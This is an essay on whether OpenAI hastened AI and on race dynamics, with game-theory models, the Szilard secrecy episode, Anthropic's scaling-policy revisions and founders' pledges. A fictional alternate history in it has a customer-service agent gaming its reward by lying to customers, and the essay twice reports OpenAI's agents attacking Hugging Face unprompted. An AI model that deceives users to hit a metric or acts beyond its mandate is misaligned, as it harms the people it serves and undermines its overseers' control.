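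Somebody replied in 2021 that openness could slow a race, because a company that can see what its rivals are doing, and knows it could catch up within weeks, has less to lose by stopping to think. He compared this to the inspections that let the United States and Russia reduce their nuclear weapons. But companies can show their work to each other without making it public, as the supporter of Yudkowsky's view pointed out, and public release brings in new competitors whom nobody is inspecting. OpenAI later became less open and withheld the technical details of GPT-4, its 2023 model, but by then others had been reading its papers for years.

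OpenAI had also tried to avoid racing. Its charter makes an unusual promise for a company: if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. In a 2018 email to Musk, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He didn't want OpenAI to take part in a race that stayed close until the end. But the charter lets OpenAI decide which rivals share its values, and by 2026 OpenAI and its competitors were saying that they needed each other's cooperation to slow down. The promise did not prevent a race, though it may have made OpenAI's staff more willing to object to one.

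### How much time OpenAI may have cost

If OpenAI did speed up AI development, whether that reduced the time for safety work depends on what was holding AI back. A comment on Critch's post explains why, using two deliberately simplified worlds.

If dangerous AI arrives once computing power becomes cheap enough, OpenAI can't change the date, and building large language models early gives everybody longer to study them. If dangerous AI instead arrives once people have had the right ideas and tried them, OpenAI made it come sooner, along with the developments leading up to it, by trying one of the most important ideas early. The table uses invented dates to show the difference.

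| | First model like ChatGPT | Dangerous AI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without OpenAI | 2027 | 2037 | 10 |
| With OpenAI, if computing power sets the date | 2022 | 2037 | 15 |
| With OpenAI, if ideas set the date | 2022 | 2032 | 10 |

If computing power sets the date, the world gains five years to study real models and loses nothing. If ideas set the date, the world loses five years overall and gains no extra time to study real models. The commenter thought the real world was closer to the second case. He estimated that without OpenAI, a model like ChatGPT would have taken three to seven years longer to develop. He thought few organizations could have bet on building a much larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and then training it with human feedback, and that even fewer would have.

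Another commenter replied that the lost years might not have been worth much. Before large language models, researchers tended to imagine an AGI that thought like a conventional computer program, and a lot of their work on aligning it would have produced nothing useful. If a year of alignment research without language models is worth a tenth of a year with them, then losing five such years means losing only half a year of useful progress. The tenth is another invented number, and some of the early work has remained more useful than it implies. But the point is serious, and it is close to Amodei's reason for thinking a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense.

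The reply leaves out everything people can do with time besides research. Governments could have used those years to learn about AI and write laws. And if AI is going to kill everyone, delaying it by five years gives people five more years to live, as the first commenter noted.

Several people have estimated how much OpenAI, or the people who warned about AI in general, sped up AI development. Some of these estimates appeared in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, a 2023 post about closing a Berkeley office for people who worked on catastrophic risks. One commenter thought that this community had hastened AI by around five years in expectation, and said he was very angry about it. Another put the chance that it was more than ten years at only about 3 percent.

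| Taken out of history | What would come later | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Similar releases by Google and others | About six months |
| OpenAI's bet on scaling | A model like ChatGPT | Three to seven years |
| The community that warned about AI | AGI | Around five years |
| The same community, even if it gave AI a ten-year head start | AGI | Under four years |
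| Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | AI progress as it stood in 2025 | Perhaps six months to a year |

The six-month figure applies if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself in 2022, when Google would still have had years of OpenAI's published research to learn from. The figure of three to seven years is longer because it assumes that OpenAI never existed and Google had to make the same discoveries on its own.

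The last estimate does conflict with the others. A world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would quite possibly have no OpenAI either, so removing them should delay AI at least as much as removing OpenAI alone. A delay of a year or less makes sense only if someone else would have made much the same bet on scaling. The disagreement is mostly about how replaceable OpenAI and these two men were. All the figures are guesses by people who follow AI closely, and the one who wrote "3 to 7 years" said he was eyeballing it.

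### Would somebody else have built it?

In a 2026 comment, a writer named Kiely made a good short case that people worried about AI did help to create OpenAI, but that something like it would probably have appeared without them, perhaps later. Kiely argued that AI was always going to be important, even when few people realized it, and that in a market economy several companies were probably going to compete to build it. Their founders would have thought of themselves as good people, so they would have found a noble reason for competing, such as keeping a monopolist from getting all the power. Musk might have needed a different sales pitch.

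A fair amount of evidence supports him. The idea of thinking machines was familiar from science fiction and from IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and Kurzweil had been predicting for years when computers would overtake people. Hinton, Sutskever and Hassabis did not need an internet forum to get them interested in AI. AI research was also cheap to start. Hinton's group trained its famous 2012 network on two graphics processors in a bedroom at a student's parents' house, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026). Google researchers invented the transformer, the type of neural network on which OpenAI based its language models.

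Training a very large model costs far more than training a network in a bedroom, so somebody had to decide that the money was worth spending. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), Altman wrote that the company's founders "set out to do something crazy, unlikely, and unprecedented". Founders tend to describe their companies this way on anniversaries. It may also be that some group was quite likely to succeed, even though this particular one was not. Taken at face value, though, his description suggests that OpenAI was harder to replace, which weakens the defense that a rival was bound to appear.

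Anthropic and xAI are very weak evidence that rivals would have appeared without OpenAI. People who had left OpenAI founded both companies, which might not exist otherwise. Companies with no such connection, like Meta, are better evidence, but their staff had also read OpenAI's papers and seen how people reacted to ChatGPT.

The argument against OpenAI could hold even if another rival would have appeared eventually. If a similar company would have started two years later, OpenAI's founding took away about two years in which DeepMind would have had no serious competitor. Losing those years could matter a lot if they came just before dangerous AI, but hardly at all if they came in 2016.

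### A world in which nobody was worried

David Manheim, who studies risks from AI, thinks people who blame Yudkowsky for the AI industry assume, without enough thought, that AI would otherwise have come later and companies would have cared just as much about safety. To show what else might have happened, he wrote an alternate history in which Yudkowsky never talked to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed.

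In his story, researchers still make their breakthrough in image recognition, but investment grows more slowly. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese labs develop language models as dull, profitable office software, and in 2021 cloud companies start selling them as "Language Parroting Systems". Hardly anyone mentions general intelligence. The companies see little reason to train the models on human preferences, because it is expensive and customers can deal with the bad outputs themselves.

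The public learns about the models only in 2025. That May, a telecom company's customer service agent, rewarded for closing complaints quickly, learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologizes, and suppliers start selling monitoring dashboards. At a chain of hospitals, agents meant to reduce questions from nurses write discharge plans in jargon, which the nurses copy without fully understanding. Patients die, and the hospitals introduce a new template.

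Then progress speeds up. The big companies discover scaling late, when chips are better and more plentiful, so training a model the size of GPT-4 costs a few million dollars rather than a hundred million or more. By 2027 they are using much stronger models internally, while outsiders believe AI has plateaued. Safety doesn't seem urgent until 2028, when people have already handed over a good deal of control.

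Manheim says that none of this is evidence, but a story like his can expose the assumption that people would have used the extra years for safety work. If AI had come five years later because nobody was worried about it, nobody would have spent those years on safety. Anyone who counts the lost years as lost safety work has to explain who would have done that work.

The story isn't evidence of how likely any of this is, since Manheim chose every event in it. The fast ending, for instance, depends partly on regulators pressing ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips, to license its technology to chipmakers during the pandemic. Chips later become abundant. The licensing has little to do with whether anyone had heard of Yudkowsky. Without it, progress after 2025 might have been much slower, and people would have had more time to notice the Friday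 accidents in Manheim's story.

He also removes much more than OpenAI. If only OpenAI had been missing, Bostrom would still have written *Superintelligence*, Hassabis would still have run DeepMind, and MIRI would still have worked on alignment. Any extra years would have gone to people who knew about the problem. So the story is a better defense of the people who gave the warnings than of the people who responded by starting a second company.

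Some readers told Manheim that his alternative history would have ended up much like the real one. He replied that they were treating technology as predetermined. He gave the examples of solar and nuclear power, which were possible in the 1970s and 1980s but languished because they lacked enthusiasm and market pressure. He questioned whether Microsoft and Facebook would have concentrated on language models if they had led the AI boom. He also pointed to the large differences between companies whose founders began with safety in mind and those whose founders did not.

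Manheim is right that an invention can sit unused for decades. But solar panels had to compete with cheap fossil fuels, whereas a chatbot that writes a decent letter is useful as soon as it works. The comparison probably shows that a delay of several years was possible, but not that it was likely. It also supports Hoffman's case, because the more it matters who founds a company and how excited people are, the more OpenAI may have changed, including how fast its rivals moved.

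### The case in OpenAI's favor

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Critch wrote that OpenAI had on the whole reduced the risk, although he put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20 percent. He had spent about twelve years trying to prevent human extinction, partly at MIRI, and had signed the open letter calling for a pause. He liked OpenAI mainly because it had released products that were useful but visibly fallible, so ordinary people could now argue about AI from experience. He also praised its testimony to Congress, and its charter, which he thought put its leaders under pressure to behave well.

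Several people agreed with him about ChatGPT. One had believed the public couldn't be convinced of the danger until it was too late, and was relieved to see serious calls for regulation. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* says that releasing AI early might lengthen the time between the world taking it seriously and people losing control of it. Its author now finds that strategy less crazy than before, and adds that rivals would have rushed to catch up whenever a model like this appeared, so OpenAI may have changed only when the rush began.

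The person who had estimated a loss of three to seven years was not persuaded. He thought almost any company with an impressive new technology would have sold it, so OpenAI deserved no special credit for doing so. And if OpenAI had brought the danger closer, thanking it for the alarm was like thanking someone for telling you about a mess they had made. He did give it credit for its charter, its nonprofit structure and its public thinking about risk. He guessed that it was better than about 90 percent of the companies that might have taken its place, but he didn't think that made up for the lost years.

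Another commenter observed that safety researchers could already use OpenAI's models before ChatGPT, so its release did less for research than for public opinion. It also brought in a lot of investment, most of it for making AI more capable. Critch's defenders asked whether the public would ever have become worried without the hype, and nobody had a convincing way to raise public concern without it.

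Critch was judging OpenAI as it was when he wrote. He said he couldn't yet tell whether he would agree with its approach to superintelligence, and expected to find out within a year or two. Many of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had already left, most of them for Anthropic. He also strongly opposed Microsoft and wanted the government to ban it from training large models, although Microsoft owed much of its position in AI to its partnership with OpenAI. Since then, OpenAI's agents have attacked another company without being told to. ChatGPT still helped public understanding, but all of this makes it harder to believe that the charter was keeping the company careful.

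Some people argue more broadly that it's better for the field to be led by people who worry about AI than by people who don't. One forum commenter said that, ten years earlier, he had expected AGI to come from finance or from companies like Google, Microsoft and Facebook that would build whatever made money. He thought the leadership of DeepMind and OpenAI was a clear improvement, and he credited Yudkowsky. In the Lightcone discussion, someone described trading a few years of time for several leading companies that at least claimed to think about safety. Another participant said he wouldn't trade the whole history of LessWrong, including the explanation of the alignment problem, for five years of delay.

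This is a reasonable defense of having warned people about AI, since the warnings influenced both companies. It is a much weaker defense of founding OpenAI. Without OpenAI, the leader would have been DeepMind, whose founders were also worried. The defense works only if a company indifferent to the danger would have overtaken DeepMind and OpenAI made that less likely. DeepMind belongs to Google, and Merchant reports that Microsoft lent OpenAI $10 billion in money and computing power, so the worried founders also ended up depending on two of the companies the commenter had feared.

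Hoffman's argument is weaker than he made it out to be, but it hasn't been refuted. OpenAI probably made large language models arrive sooner, perhaps by a year or more, and its success encouraged others to hurry. It is much less certain that DeepMind would have used a longer lead well, or that researchers would have got much out of the extra time. The founding may well have made the danger worse, but nobody has good enough evidence to be as confident of that as Yudkowsky was in his thread.

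### Why this is not a case against advice to stop

Even if Yudkowsky is right about OpenAI, it doesn't follow that telling companies to stop does harm. Hoffman's essay is about people who heard a warning, wanted to help, and funded something that in his view made the problem worse. He says the people giving the warnings had asked for work on alignment before any rush to make AI more powerful, but OpenAI's main strategy was to hire top researchers to make it more powerful.

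If the founding of OpenAI did harm, it is an example of people acting on a warning in the wrong way. It is not evidence against advice to stop, because Altman did not switch from a harmless plan to building AGI after somebody told him not to, and he did not stop and get replaced by a worse company.

Critics can fairly reply that advice to stop usually includes a warning, and that the warning may attract people as earlier ones did. An adviser should count that as a drawback. But she can also tell a founder that a second company would make the first one hurry. Hoffman made that argument in 2017, when OpenAI already existed and an investor in AI safety was about to join its board.

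## What happens when only the careful stop

OpenAI's founders heard warnings and built AI anyway, so their case doesn't show what happens when a developer takes advice to stop. The main objection to such advice is that it might work mainly on founders who already worry about the danger, since those who think it is imaginary have no reason to listen. That could leave AI to people who worry less. This problem, called selective compliance, is why Scott Alexander feared that criticism would help reckless companies get ahead.

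Laws can have the same effect. If the public demanded limits on companies that say they are building AGI, the limits might restrict the ones with safety teams but miss a company that builds much the same thing and calls it a productivity tool.

### A careful company and a careless one

Suppose two companies, one careful and one careless, are racing to build the first very powerful AI. The numbers here are invented. The chance of disaster is 10 percent if the careful company wins and 30 percent if the careless one does. Each is equally likely to win, so the overall risk is 20 percent. If the careful company quits and nothing else changes, the careless company is certain to win and the risk rises to 30 percent.

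But the careless company would probably act differently once it was alone, because a company with no rival can slow down and test more without falling behind. The careful company's quitting would have helped if the careless company's risk fell below 20 percent, but would still have done harm if it fell only to 25 percent. So the careful company has to guess how much of its rival's 30 percent risk comes from hurrying and how much from not caring.

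Whether the careful company should quit also depends on who is ahead. If it has only a one in ten chance of winning, the risk with both companies racing is 28 percent, and the careless company, left alone, would have to cut its risk only slightly for quitting to make sense. If the careful company has an 80 percent chance of winning, the risk with both racing is 14 percent, and the careless company would have to cut its risk by more than half. The case against quitting is much stronger for a leader than for a small company far behind. A leader also has more room to slow down without quitting.

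Suppose an adviser urges both companies to stop. The careful one has a 20 percent chance of listening and the careless one has a 5 percent chance, independently, and nobody replaces a company that stops. The expected risk rises from 20 percent to 21.3 percent, even though it would be zero if both stopped. Her advice would leave the risk unchanged if the careless company had about a 14 percent chance of listening. So advice to stop can lower the risk when careless people are somewhat harder to persuade than careful ones, but probably not when they are only a quarter as likely to listen.

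### Why racing makes teams less safe

How much a rival would relax depends partly on why it was cutting corners. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams that cut corners only because they are racing.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

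A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If *μ* is 0.5, even the weakest team might overtake the strongest by taking enough risks. If *μ* is 10, the strongest team nearly always wins.

The teams also care who wins. A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders were afraid of Hassabis becoming an AGI dictator, so their enmity in this sense was presumably high.

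Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning goes up by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

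*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, the safety level is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. With five such teams it is 80 percent. If the two teams had half the enmity, the risk would be zero.

The result changes when every team knows the others' capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing a level just below 0.2, and would, because it prefers a 20 percent chance of success to none. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.3. The runner-up could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would gain it nothing. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity, up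 to a maximum of 1. Hoffman made much the same argument about DeepMind when he said that a company with a comfortable lead could take its time.

The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas, with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
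| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams take chances in that situation, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Teams that know nothing about each other are the safest, which seems to count against the suggestion that OpenAI's openness could have slowed the race by letting companies see what their rivals were doing. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust each other, and trust reduces enmity. If ability matters little, teams with little enmity can also be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

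### When leaving helps

In most versions of this model, the world becomes safer when a team leaves. With only two teams, leaving removes the danger, because the remaining team has nobody to beat and takes full precautions. But in the example of the careful and careless companies, leaving raised the risk to 30 percent.

The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues assume all the teams are alike. Every team understands what its precautions do and thinks a disaster is equally bad, so the only reason to cut corners is to beat a rival. A real company may cut corners because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, wants revenue, or is bad at testing. Those reasons don't go away when a rival leaves. If the remaining team chose a safety level of 0.7 whatever anyone else did, the risk would be 30 percent again.

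The model doesn't settle whether a careful company should stop, but it helps identify what the two sides disagree about. People who think developers are mostly sensible but rushed should expect a withdrawal to help, while those who think the other developers don't believe in the danger should expect it to hurt. There is some evidence for both views. Rivalry made Google and Facebook rush out products after ChatGPT appeared, but Page had dismissed Musk's fears years earlier, when Google was well ahead.

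Leaving may also do less good than the model suggests. In the model, a team that leaves is gone, but the staff of a real company could join a rival and its investors could fund a replacement. The model also includes no danger from anyone except the winner. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had won, so a trailing company's precautions matter too. Such a company has one more reason to stop if it can't make its own models safe.

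Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, which reduces the number of competitors while keeping the careful ones. If the two invented companies merged under the careful company's rules, the risk would be 10 percent or less. OpenAI makes a similar promise in its charter, to help a safety-minded project that is close to AGI. The hard part would be getting the careless company to accept the careful one's rules.

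### One company can speed up but not stop the race

Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people are each deciding whether some action would do more good than harm, and any one of them can take it alone. The action will happen if the most optimistic person favors it, even if everyone else is against it. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the discovery is widely known.

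The problem gets worse as the group grows. If an action is harmful and each person has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking it is good, one person will take it 10 percent of the time. With five people judging independently, at least one will take it 41 percent of the time.

Building a more powerful AI is an action of this kind because one company can do it alone, whereas stopping AI requires everybody to agree. If five companies each had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping, the chance that all five would stop would be only 59 percent.

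The companies that keep going are also likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Suppose five companies put the risk of disaster at 5, 10, 20, 30 and 35 percent, and the true risk is the average, 20 percent. If each company stops when its own estimate is above 15 percent, only the two with estimates of 5 and 10 percent continue. They keep building because they underestimated the risk, not because they are selfish or reckless.

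Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks before acting on their own judgment. That is a good argument against founding an AI company because you alone are convinced it will help, and it also applies to people who give warnings. If nine people decide not to publish a vivid essay on superintelligence because it would attract builders, but a tenth publishes one, builders can still read it.

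### Anthropic's promise to stop alone

Anthropic once promised to stop if its models became too dangerous, whether or not its rivals stopped too. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) divided AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities needed better protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic became able to build such models before it could protect them, it would pause training, delay releases, or both.

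To support the promise, Anthropic planned to test for dangerous abilities every time a model's effective computing power grew fourfold, and to set the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It also planned to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

Anthropic also said in a footnote that another company's model posing a catastrophic risk didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so, because that reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom. It made an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in consultation with governments.

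By May 2025, the policy, then in version 2.2, contained a much broader exception. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent safeguards, since its models would then add only a little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Anthropic still promised to pause training if its security wasn't ready, but it had begun to judge its own risks partly by those of its competitors.

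In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the general promise. In explaining the change, version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies would no longer be in a position to study safety. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

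Three narrower commitments replaced the promise. They mostly concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which it defined at the time as models that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic committed to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
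| All competitors with such models can strongly argue that they have contained the risk | Delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Try hard to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic does not commit to delay when it is level with a careless competitor, which is the situation in the example of the two companies. When it is ahead, it promises to use its lead for safety, but only until the lead is gone. This is similar to the leading team's strategy in the race model, except that Anthropic promises to use the whole lead, which a company free to choose might not do.

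Anthropic also restricted its use of the argument that others are dangerous anyway. If it relies on that argument to go ahead when the overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to get governments to act. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

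Competition was only part of the reason for the change. In the post announcing it, Anthropic (2026) said that its danger thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to meet some of the requirements, such as protecting its models from the most capable foreign intelligence services. These are reasons to doubt that the old policy would have worked even without competition. But competition seems to have mattered most to one executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

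The same announcement contains some evidence against leaving the field. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of Anthropic's original one, and Anthropic credits its own influence, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. If it is right, a careful company that stays can make its rivals somewhat safer, which the two-company example leaves out. But copying a policy is much weaker evidence of this than stopping when the policy requires it.

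The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought it better to admit this openly than to break the commitments quietly later. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July keeps that clarification and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in situations its commitments don't cover.

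On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was for six weeks, with a possible extension in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic acted alone, even though it had given up its promise to stop alone. But the delay was short, and a company can go on training and using a model it hasn't released, so this was much less than the pause Anthropic promised in 2023. By early December, nobody could tell whether its rivals would take advantage of the delay.

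### "Others will do it anyway"

Critics point out that everyone in a race can use this reasoning. Altman used it about Google in 2015. Anthropic now uses it about its competitors, who can say the same about Anthropic. A company that abandons a promise to stop also gives its rivals one less reason to expect restraint from anyone.

An argument can be true even if it is convenient for everyone who makes it. If five companies are determined to build AI, each is right that the other four will continue. But the critics can show that holding such a belief may help make it true. Grace illustrates this with a game in which two sides each own ten units of wealth. Building AI costs one unit, and if only one side builds, it takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both sides lose everything. The table shows one side's average gain or loss.

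| | Rival doesn't build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −1 | −6 |
| This side doesn't build | 0 | −10 |

Each side does best to build if it expects the other to build, and to refrain if it expects the other to refrain. Both would be best off if neither built, but if each expects the other to build, both will. With these stakes, copying the rival is the best choice when the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent, each side does better by building, regardless of what the other does. If destruction means a loss of 100 units instead of ten, copying becomes the best choice at about 8 percent. The figures are invented, but they show that people who take the danger seriously may be in a race mainly because they expect one. Mutual promises are one way to change that expectation.

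The argument also places very little limit on what a careful company may do. Suppose the careful company in the earlier example gets worse under pressure, until its own risk is 25 percent. With both companies racing, the overall risk is then 27.5 percent. That is lower than the 30 percent if it quit, so it can still argue that staying is better. It could argue the same if its own risk were 29 percent. And if its presence makes the careless company hurry, 30 percent is the wrong figure for the risk if it quit.

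In a more careful version of the builders' argument, Amodei writes that when a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. That is true, but founders and researchers helped to create that situation. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj doubts that anybody else was about to spend millions of dollars training language models when people who worried about AI began pushing for it. He thinks American companies may have started the race they feared by trying to stay ahead of China. Nobody knows whether he is right about the early years. By 2026, though, a Chinese company had released a model that he describes as nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best at a fraction of the price. An American company that stopped could no longer assume that nobody else would continue.

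### Szilard asks physicists to keep a secret

henryaj compares this history to that of Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who realized in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Szilard patented the idea and got the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. In early 1939, physicists learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, somebody might be able to build a bomb. Szilard, who was then in New York, asked other physicists not to publish anything that would help Germany find out.

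Several of them agreed. Eugene Wigner, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf, who had also come to the United States from Europe, helped Szilard persuade others. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, disliked secrecy and thought a bomb unlikely, but went along with it. In March, Szilard's and Fermi's teams both found the neutrons. They sent their papers to a journal to prove when they had made the discovery, but asked it to delay publication.

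Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused to hold back publication. Szilard had written to him in February, but Joliot's team published its own evidence of the neutrons in March. After further appeals, the team replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work. Fermi then saw no point in waiting, and the Columbia papers came out in April. A week later, the French team published an estimate that each split atom released between three and four neutrons. Within days, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a new explosive.

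So one refusal was enough to end the effort, as we would expect from the unilateralist's curse. Joliot opposed the Nazis and wasn't reckless by nature, but he wasn't persuaded, and he gave a version of the argument that others would do it anyway. The physicists who had kept quiet lost little, because they had continued their research and could publish as soon as the agreement failed. An AI company that had dismissed its staff could not recover so quickly. Szilard's plea was also narrower than most advice to stop, because he wanted physicists to keep their results secret, not to give up the work.

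Secrecy worked better in 1940, after the war had begun. The physicist Gregory Breit organized American journals to hold back sensitive papers. Szilard also persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists concluded from their own measurements that graphite was unsuitable, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. By then a committee decided what to publish, so secrecy no longer depended on each physicist separately agreeing with Szilard.

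Szilard had meanwhile changed his approach. In the summer of 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible bomb, and he later worked on the American project. He was right that Germany was interested, but like many of his colleagues he overestimated how far it would get. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without having built a working reactor, two months before the United States tested its first bomb.

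## What funders and founders give up by staying out

Someone who turned down the chance to invest in Anthropic in 2021 gave up a fortune, while the physicists who kept quiet at Szilard's request in 1939 gave up very little. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic's founders, many of its staff and some of its early investors worry about AI, and they have promised to give away much of the money they made. If people like them stay out of AI, the profits go to people with other plans for the money. Those who favor getting involved say that people who stay out would also lose a say in what the companies do, early access to new models, the chance to recruit the best researchers, and the chance to be heard by governments. These claims need separate evidence, because an investor can make a lot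 of money from a company that ignores her advice.

### The worried investors

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues founded Anthropic after losing trust in Altman and leaving OpenAI. The journalist Karen Hao reports that they felt they had to hurry, because training a leading model was getting so expensive that the chance to start a competitor might soon disappear.

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were among the first investors. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in a later round. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was then a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the money and time people give.

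Tallinn had already owned about 1 percent of DeepMind, so he has backed two frontier companies. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and in March 2023 he signed its open letter asking every AI company to pause. He evidently didn't think having careful companies at the frontier had made it safe to continue. He may not have regretted his investments, since an investor can prefer a careful company to a careless one and still want both to stop.

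Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The couple are the main donors to Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and other causes.

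### What Anthropic's wealth has paid for so far

In January 2026 Anthropic's seven founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which Fortune (2026) reported was then about $3.7 billion each. That made the pledge worth around $21 billion. By March it was worth $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' shares at about $99 billion in total. At the price of the public sale in November, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

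The founders' pledge is the largest of several promises. Anthropic committed 5 percent of its shares to a new fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), and its board may add another 2 percent each time the company's value rises by half. Anthropic also matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, giving three shares for every one pledged by longer-serving staff. Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the cost.

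| Promised money | Approximate value | When it can be spent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching shares | $53 billion | As employees give |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Mostly within a year of the sale, if they choose |

The values are based on slightly different share prices in November, but they total roughly $250 billion. If a twentieth of that went to AI safety, it would be more than Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

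Very little of this money has gone anywhere yet. Anthropic told investors that the founders' pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intended to do. The founders have not settled the amounts or the recipients. The gifts Anthropic has already promised are much smaller, and Canelakes lists the main ones:

- $200 million to study and deal with AI's effects on jobs
- $150 million for a fellowship that places people at nonprofits to help them use AI
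- $50 million for nonprofits around San Francisco, starting with $500,000 for a food bank, a homeless shelter and others
- $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards

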